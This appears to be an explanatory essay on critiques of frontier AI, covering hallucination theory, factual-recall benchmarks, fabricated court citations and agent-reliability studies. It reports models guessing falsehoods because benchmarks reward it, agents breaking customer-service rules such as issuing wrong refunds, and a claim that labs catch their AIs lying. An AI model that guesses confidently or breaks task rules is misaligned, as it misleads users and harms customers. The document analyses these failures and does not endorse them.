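# Is frontier AI premature, overhyped and unreliable? The critiques and the replies

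## What do the critics claim, and who are they?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies (labs) that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since about 2021, critics have made three charges against the labs: that they release models before the models are ready, that the models are unreliable and oversold, and that the pursuit of profit weakens safety. Some of these critics think AI is weaker than advertised, while others think it is so powerful that nobody should rush it. Evidence against one critic's case can therefore support another's.

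### The charges, in a form that evidence can settle

Critics who say that models are released too early argue that staff and outside testers get too little time with them, that longer tests would have caught some of the faults in released models, and that those faults then hurt people. Evidence for this could come from records of how long testers had a model and from incidents traced to behaviour nobody had tested. The labs usually answer with iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models early and in stages so that they can learn from real use and correct faults as they go. That answer fails if the same faults return in model after model, or if one of them does damage that no later fix can undo.

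The complaint that models are unreliable and oversold combines two criticisms. The first concerns how often models present a false statement as fact (a hallucination), whether an agent that succeeded today will succeed tomorrow, and whether models' reasoning carries over to problems unlike their training data. The second concerns what companies have said about the models in forecasts, launch announcements and sales pitches. Either problem can occur without the other, since a lab may admit the faults of an unreliable model or promise more than an excellent one can do. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) borrows a taxonomy from Raji and colleagues, who sort failures by where they arise: in conception (no system could do the task at all), in engineering, in deployment, and in communication, where sellers overstate what a system does. Hype, in the ordinary sense of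 claims that go beyond the evidence, covers only the failures of communication.

The charge about profit is harder to establish because motives leave few records. Evidence can include a lab dropping safety commitments when a rival launches, test periods shrinking before a release, or staff resigning and explaining why. But one version of the charge does not depend on the models' quality. Green (2026), writing with Shreya Chowdhary and Justine Zhang in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, calls hype a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it concentrates money and power in the industry, pushes AI into every sector and leaves the public without a say. Test scores could not refute that claim, but figures on who owns the industry and who gets to decide about it might.

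### What a language model is, and what it can do in late 2026

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. Training begins with an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it, as Bender notes, from libraries of pirated books. The network predicts the next fragment, and a program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and shifts the weights a little to make that fragment more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual fragment. The penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.69 for 50%, and zero for 100%. Over trillions of fragments the network learns grammar, facts and programming languages, because these all help lower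 the penalty.

At this stage the model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions, so the lab trains it further. People rate its answers, and the lab adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer they prefer. More recently, labs have also let models work through long problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded them when the final answer was right. The newsletter Understanding AI credits this method, reinforcement learning, with the "reasoning models" that began to appear in late 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, dislikes it because a single verdict at the end is applied to thousands of intermediate steps, good and bad alike. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". The method also works best where a machine can check the answer, which helps to explain why models have improved so fast at code and mathematics.

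An agent is a language model run in a loop, which can continue for hours. The model writes a command to open a file, search for a phrase or run a test, for example. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then writes its next command.

Researchers mostly measure capability, what a model can do, with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are. Suppose two models get the same benchmark score by each solving 90 tasks out of 100. One fails on the same ten every time, so its users soon learn to do those themselves. The other fails on a different ten at each attempt, without warning, so its users have to check everything. Bender objects even to inferring capability from a benchmark score. In her view, a high score on a finite set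 of tasks does not establish an ability such as reasoning without a theory of how the system reaches its answers.

Unlike the chatbots of 2023, the strongest models of December 2026 work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the leading labs' code, find serious security flaws in other people's code, and have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. They are weaker at work without a clear right answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe rapid progress on tasks where a checker can verify success and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they set frontier agents to do AI research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

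### Four groups of critics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught for many years at New York University, is the best known of the technical sceptics. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained a small neural network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers written in binary. The network coped with some even numbers it had never seen, but failed systematically on odd numbers. Even numbers in binary end in 0, so the network had never been trained to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that such networks are good at filling in between known examples but bad at going beyond them, and he thinks language models share this defect. He proposes to fix it with neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older, rule-based programs.

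In that interview, from about the end of 2024, Marcus also said that generative AI does not work for formal reasoning. That claim has not held up, since models now write long proofs that a proof-checking program accepts. His case in late 2026 is more about money and reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) concedes that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected, but maintains that the models still follow instructions poorly and may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions going into them. He makes the other charges too, telling AFP in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* that investors' demand for returns would push AI companies towards selling users' private data. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he rejected the idea that companies can police themselves.

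Critics of the industry's power start instead by asking who gains from AI. They include Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; the sociologist Alex Hanna; Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; and Ben Green of the University of Michigan. For Bender, "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label for a grant proposal. It still groups protein-folding software with face matching and chatbots, so the success of one lends credit to the rest. It also hides the people who label data and rate answers, often for very low pay. Interviewed by Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru also points to the environmental harm from data centres.

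Bender argues that chatbots impress people so much because nobody can make sense of language without imagining a mind behind it. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this with ELIZA, his 1966 chatbot, which used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. This is a good explanation of why people might trust a chatbot too much, but it doesn't establish how good the chatbot is. Bender's claim that AI products are separate, purpose-built systems fits a chess program better than a current language model, which translates, writes code and proves theorems with the same weights.

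Some in this camp dislike the emphasis on hype. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, a July 2025 essay, warns fellow critics that dismissing AI as a con or a bubble is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. Bender and Hanna had just published a book titled *The AI Con*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are often classed as sceptics, though Narayanan said "We're not AI skeptics" in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to a machine-learning conference. They compare AI's importance with that of the industrial revolution, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change (their "normal technology" thesis). They therefore think the industry mainly exaggerates how fast change will come. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* also criticised products that cannot work as advertised, above all software that predicts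 how individual people will behave. Critics of the industry's power find these views too mild. *AI Scams Are the Point*, The New Republic's review of the book, faults them for neglecting who controls AI and to what ends. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters objects to the word "normal" itself.

Safety critics believe that AI is already powerful, will soon be far more so, and is being developed by companies that are moving too fast to control it. Several used to work at the labs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches human level within a few years and then rapidly improves itself. "We're catching our AIs lying," he said in an interview that Prospect quotes. The writer Nate Soares expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In autumn 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic because he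 feared AI would wipe out humanity. That same autumn Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of that happening within roughly ten years at 10%. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, reports both statements with open hostility and complains that neither man offered evidence.

| Group | Released too soon | Unreliable and oversold | Profit weakens safety | Main quarrel |
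|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sceptics (Marcus) | Yes | Yes, the core of the case | Yes | With safety critics: language models will not lead to human-level AI |
| Critics of industry power (Bender, Hanna, Gebru, Green) | Yes, sellers skip rigorous tests | Yes, though Green sets accuracy aside | Yes, the core of the case | With safety critics: talk of doom serves the industry |
| Researchers who expect slow spread (Narayanan, Kapoor) | Seldom; they put society's resilience first | In part: the speed of change, and some products | In part | With safety critics: no sudden takeoff |
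| Safety critics (Kokotajlo, Soares, Coxon) | Yes, the core of the case | No, most people underrate AI | Yes, companies race each other | With all the rest: AI may soon surpass people |

The critics disagree most deeply about how powerful AI could become. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". Kapoor and colleagues argue more mildly that some of the industry's strongest critics share many AI chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Technical sceptics and safety critics can therefore sign the same petition for regulation even though one group must be badly wrong about what needs regulating.

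### Who answers them

Researchers at the labs publish their own test results and defend staged release. Forecasters make dated predictions and score them afterwards. Kokotajlo is a forecaster, so he belongs on both sides of the argument. Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task an agent can complete; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities; and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks and computing power. Narayanan also leads a team of independent evaluators. Both sides rely on the evaluators' results, which include some of the best evidence of both misbehaviour and progress.

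Some replies fit no camp. Karpathy thinks the need to raise money has led AI leaders to make unrealistic promises. In October 2025 he spoke of a "decade of agents", rather than the year the industry had advertised, but he was still "very bullish" on the technology. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attacks Narayanan and Kapoor from the opposite direction, arguing that controlling AI does require technical breakthroughs.

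### How the debate moved, 2021 to 2026

The criticism began among researchers. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two co-authors published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which described language models as stitching words together without reference to meaning. In a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued against the idea that scale alone would lead to human-level AI. After ChatGPT came out that November, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the 2021 paper on Twitter: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". In May 2023 Altman and Marcus appeared together at a Senate hearing, where both urged politicians to consider regulation. That August, Marcus raised the possibility that generative AI would be a financial dud.

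Late in 2024 Marcus had some reason to feel vindicated, because the biggest training runs seemed to be giving less than the labs had hoped. But reasoning models arrived in the same months, and progress resumed by a different method. *AI 2027* appeared in the spring of 2025, as did *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Bender and Hanna argued against AI hype on the radio, in Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that summer, and Marcus counted it in his favour in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) did not claim it as support for their own view. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had come round to that view because of one weak model had possibly not understood it.

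During 2026 the argument turned to danger and money. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside computer systems, and the labs announced a series of mathematical results. In a September column for MIT Technology Review, also published in Japanese as *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, Gebru and Bender (2026) blamed the break-ins on poor security at the companies and called the mathematics less novel than it looked. Their judgement on the mathematics predates the machine-checked proofs of October and November. A wave of hacks in October prompted Marcus (2026) to list present harms, from deepfake pornography to phishing, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* By 13 November he was citing falling share prices as signs of a bursting bubble, with the chipmaker Nvidia down 29% in six months and the data-centre company CoreWeave down 54%. Those falls bear on whether investors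 paid too much, but are poor evidence about what the models can do.

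## Why do language models state falsehoods, and how often?

Of the faults that critics list, hallucination has the most fully developed theory. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers trace such answers to the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text, and to the tests labs later use to choose the best version of a model. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added experiments on the effect of these tests.

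### Why true text still leads to false statements

In the first stage, the penalty on each prediction pushes the network's probabilities towards the real frequencies in its training text. A network whose probabilities match those frequencies is calibrated, like a weather forecaster who is right 30% of the time when forecasting a 30% chance of rain. This works well for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns that recur millions of times, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the date never appeared in the training text, a calibrated network can only spread its probability over 365 dates, and any date it gives has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to sorting pet photographs by the pet's birthday, a task at which any algorithm would fail.

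To estimate how many such gaps a network has, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher notes 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species that appear in the notebook only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is then about 5%. In the same way, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text indicates how much the text leaves out altogether. The hallucination rate must be at least that share, less some corrections:

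error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, W is the number of wrong answers available for each question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the network is. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each. A perfectly calibrated network would therefore get at least about 19% of such facts wrong. The bound holds with 99% probability for any learning method. Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support it.

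Behind this lies a more general argument, that writing only true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile, because it gives every statement a probability. One simply marks as true whatever gets more than 1/F, where F is the number of plausible falsehoods. Now suppose the model sorts badly. If it puts falsehoods above the line, it will also write them fairly often. If it puts truths below the line, calibration does the damage, because the model must then give the region below the line about as much total probability as the training text does. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths down there, so they receive nearly all of it. With V for the number of valid statements, the result is:

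error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − V/F − δ

For birthdays the model has never seen, it can do no better than chance at sorting correct dates from incorrect ones. It therefore sorts about half of them wrongly, and its error rate when stating these birthdays approaches 100%.

Both results assume error-free training text and apply to the base model, which is the network after the first stage of training. Real text contains mistakes, which would raise the rate of falsehoods. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the text wouldn't solve the problem, because the network would learn how often writers admit ignorance, and their gaps in knowledge differ from the network's.

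The first formula also gives a floor for only one kind of error. Where nearly every fact recurs in the training text, the floor is zero, and models do rarely get country capitals wrong. Yet they often invent books and articles, even though authors and publishers mention the real ones repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. They explain miscounted letters similarly. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models read words in chunks, such as EEP and SEE, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a sister model that reasons at length, spelled the word out and found the single D. Better models can eliminate errors like these, but they can't supply a birthday that is missing from their training text.

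### Why the guessing survives later training

Labs train the base model further, partly to make it more truthful, and this removes many errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to the benchmarks used to test models. They reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score an admission of ignorance lower (3 or 4 points out of 10) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

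Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing, so guessing has an expected score of 0.6 and abstaining scores 0. The model should guess, even if it is only 1% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose a different scale, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence the examiner wants. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The same guess now has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The break-even confidence is always t. They also want the question to state the rule, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses to the penalty for being wrong.

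A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini, but its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%.

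They also tried a simple remedy on four stronger models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Going by the published scores, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Right answers also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a lab that chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

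I would hold this explanation a little loosely, one might say, given who offers it: 

three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the argument shifts some of the blame onto other people's leaderboards. A lab decides for itself which scores to chase.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Some critics think the problem is more fundamental than grading. Gary Smith, an emeritus economist at Pomona College, argues in *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (Mind Matters) that the models are inherently unreliable because they find statistical patterns in words without connecting those words to the world. He says they therefore cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, and that making them bigger will not help. His examples include an Air Canada chatbot that misstated the airline's bereavement-fare policy, which led to a lawsuit that the airline lost.

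The ask-twice remedy is evidence against the strong form of this claim. It removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but also about a seventh of the right ones. That could not happen if nothing in the models' output separated truth from error. But the signal is inconsistent. When the researchers stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models, without the remedy, still answered so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

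*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the claim, using Cantor's diagonal argument. The proof lists every model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. It then defines a "truth" in which the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. A variant of the proof makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

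The proof makes the strong assumption that every question has exactly one correct output. Any other output counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know", unless that happens to be the correct output. The proof also chooses the correct outputs specifically so that every model on the list gets some wrong. Those outputs are computable, so some other program gets them all right. Xu and colleagues show that no single program can be right for every possible set of correct outputs, a limit that applies to all software, not just language models.

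The proof also doesn't show how often models make errors. Suzuki, He and colleagues reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that this inevitability cannot explain the practical problem. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely be wrong in use. For example, if each question on an endless list is asked half as often as the one before it, a model that gets only the questions after the twentieth wrong will err on less than one in a million of the questions people ask.

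Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never state a falsehood. Their theorem implies that such a program is badly calibrated, but a finished product doesn't need to reproduce the frequencies of its training text. Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination would count the same program as hallucinating on nearly every question, so the two results don't contradict each other. An earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala uses a third definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition counts something as a fact only if it belongs to the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

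The reply is correct if a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, because a model that can abstain need not hallucinate. But a model that abstains on nearly everything is useless, so in practice it matters how many correct answers a lab must give up to avoid false ones.

### How often the leading models guess wrongly

The best current figures on this come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. The firm launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions, which a language-model agent wrote from authoritative sources, and in October 2026 it removed those that had become too easy. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to get right that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

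In autumn 2026, two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, each had a rate of 4%. (Effort is a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers.) The firm's scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort imply a rate of about 57%.

These numbers are easy to misread. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, more than any other model, and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 12% wrong. The table compares it with an invented model that knows less and abstains more.

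| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 12/21 = 57% | 12/91 = 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 40 | 18 | 42 | 18/60 = 30% | 18/58 = 31% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has almost twice the hallucination rate but a third fewer wrong answers. The last column is the better guide to how far to trust an answer. A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, since a program that never answered would score 0%. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

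The best models now give wrong answers much less often. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, found that the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, got only 39% of questions right. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49 of every 100 questions. That is four times as many as Claude Fable 5.2 gives on a version without the easiest questions.

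The rate of falsehoods ranges from 4% to about 57%, and I think the GPT-5-mini experiment shows that it is largely a design choice. An added instruction raised the same network's share of wrong answers from 21% to 77%. Guessing produced 5.8 more right answers per 100 questions but 55.9 more wrong ones, nearly ten for each right answer gained. A lab that releases a model that often guesses has accepted this kind of trade, whether or not it meant to.

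But the spread overstates how much freedom labs have. As a model learns more, the questions it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, including those where it has learned something false and has no basis for abstaining. A little knowledge can make abstaining harder. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no Māori, which can simply say it doesn't know, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it knows enough to answer. A rate of 4% also doesn't show how many questions the Gemini models declined but could have answered.

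### News answers, court filings and web search

The questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard, so its figures don't carry over to everyday use. The newest broadcaster-led audit of everyday use is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

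The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate than the headline 45%, but it also includes outdated news. Broadcasters also have a stake in how AI companies use their work. The EBU and BBC found some improvement on an earlier BBC study but caution that the two are not directly comparable. The audit is now more than a year old, and Gemini's last place in it contrasts with the 4% for Google's newest models, but the two tests measure different things. A model can be good at admitting ignorance and still credit a story to the wrong newspaper.

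Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in which a judge found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases, but cases involving lawyers have also grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

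None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. The count would rise if more lawyers used the tools or if judges checked more carefully, even if the models improved. The count also includes warnings and some cases where AI use was only alleged, and most entries do not identify the tool. It does show that trained professionals, with their reputations at stake, keep passing on fabrications they could have checked. When American courts imposed monetary sanctions on lawyers, the median was $3,000.

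Web search addresses a cause of falsehoods that the theory identifies, which is that some facts are rare or missing in training. Software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the text the model reads. Kalai and colleagues accept that this reduces hallucinations, but under ordinary grading a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. The model also has to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" when a programmer's question about MCP clearly means the Model Context Protocol.

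Legal research tools can still state falsehoods even though they retrieve real cases before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those products have had time to improve, but in April 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel. Even with retrieval, a model can also misreport what a real source says, which is harder to spot. For a British immigration case of November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated precedent and four misrepresented ones. Checking that each case existed would have exposed only the fabricated one.

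## Can an agent that usually succeeds be depended on?

A chatbot's false statement does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes, for example by refunding the wrong amount or deleting a file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependably agents behave and concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The result fits the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the paper, that AI will spread slowly because a business can't easily hand work to a system whose failures it can't foresee. Marcus and other technical sceptics make the same complaint about reliability.

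### Two agents that both score 90%

Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent completes, often from a single attempt at each. The two models with the same score compared earlier could be agent A, which has a 90% chance of success on every task, and agent B, which always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

Repeating each task shows the difference between A and B. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. With five attempts, A has a 99.999% chance of at least one success but only about a 59% chance of five in a row. B averages 90% on both measures, because its attempts at any one task all end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues use a related score called outcome consistency. They measure the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results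 across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

| | Agent A | Agent B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five | 99.999% | 90% |
| Five successes in a row | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A user can plan around B if the work repeats. On an unfamiliar kind of task, though, B is as risky as A, and retrying never helps. With a second attempt, A gets 99% of tasks right if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. Programmers often have such a check in their automated tests, so A may be the better agent for them.

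Real agents fall between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Four kinds of reliability

In safety engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this can't yet be calculated for agents, because nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and requests an agent will encounter. Instead, they created twelve scores between 0 and 1, based on four concerns that recur in the standards for aviation, nuclear power and similar industries.

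Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. The researchers compare the outcomes of different runs, the mix of actions (how many searches, file edits and so on) and the order of those actions. They score the consistency of costs as exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean. A CV of 20% gives a score of 0.82.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are tool failures, changes in data format, and reworded instructions. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same treatment as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

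Predictability is how well a user can tell from an agent's stated confidence whether it will succeed. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reported more confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Confidence reported at random would score 0.5.

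Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97.

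Safety has a narrow meaning in the study, namely how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm that does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out of the average because including it could make an agent look excellent if it behaved well 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1%.

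### What improved and what hardly did

The team tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works in customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

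Each model attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it. They then ran the tasks again with five rewordings of each instruction, with tools that had a 20% chance of failing, and with altered names and data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model searched the records of the runs for cases where the agent broke a rule, such as by changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

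The study's public dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has scores for all 15 agents. Here are three of them.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Highest overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
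| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Rule-breaking fell most clearly, from 33% of tasks for the least accurate agent to 1% for the most accurate. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Nine of the 15 agents have a harm score below 0.5 on the dashboard, which means their average violation was worse than medium, although Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity.

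Calibration improved too, and the researchers single out Anthropic's Claude models for it. But some of the improvement may be a by-product of accuracy. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so it will seem better calibrated as it solves more tasks. The most accurate agent, at 80% accuracy, has a calibration of 0.80, a Brier score of 0.81 and a discrimination of 0.54, almost exactly what it would get by claiming certainty every time. Predicting its average success rate of 80% for every task would have given a better Brier score, 0.84. The agent with the highest overall reliability does much better than its accuracy alone would explain, so for some models the gain in calibration is real.

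Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell for some of the most recent models. The most accurate agent's stated confidence is almost useless for deciding which results to check.

The researchers judged that consistency had hardly improved. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their use of resources also varied, with an average coefficient of variation between 21% and 39%. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than the models they replaced.

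Over five runs, a task scores 1 for outcome consistency if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. An average of 0.85 therefore means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had different outcomes across the five runs. That is a lot for a business that wants to treat two customers alike. Still, an agent like A with 80% accuracy would average only 0.49 over five runs, so the most accurate agent, at 0.85, is much closer to B.

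### How far the finding can be trusted

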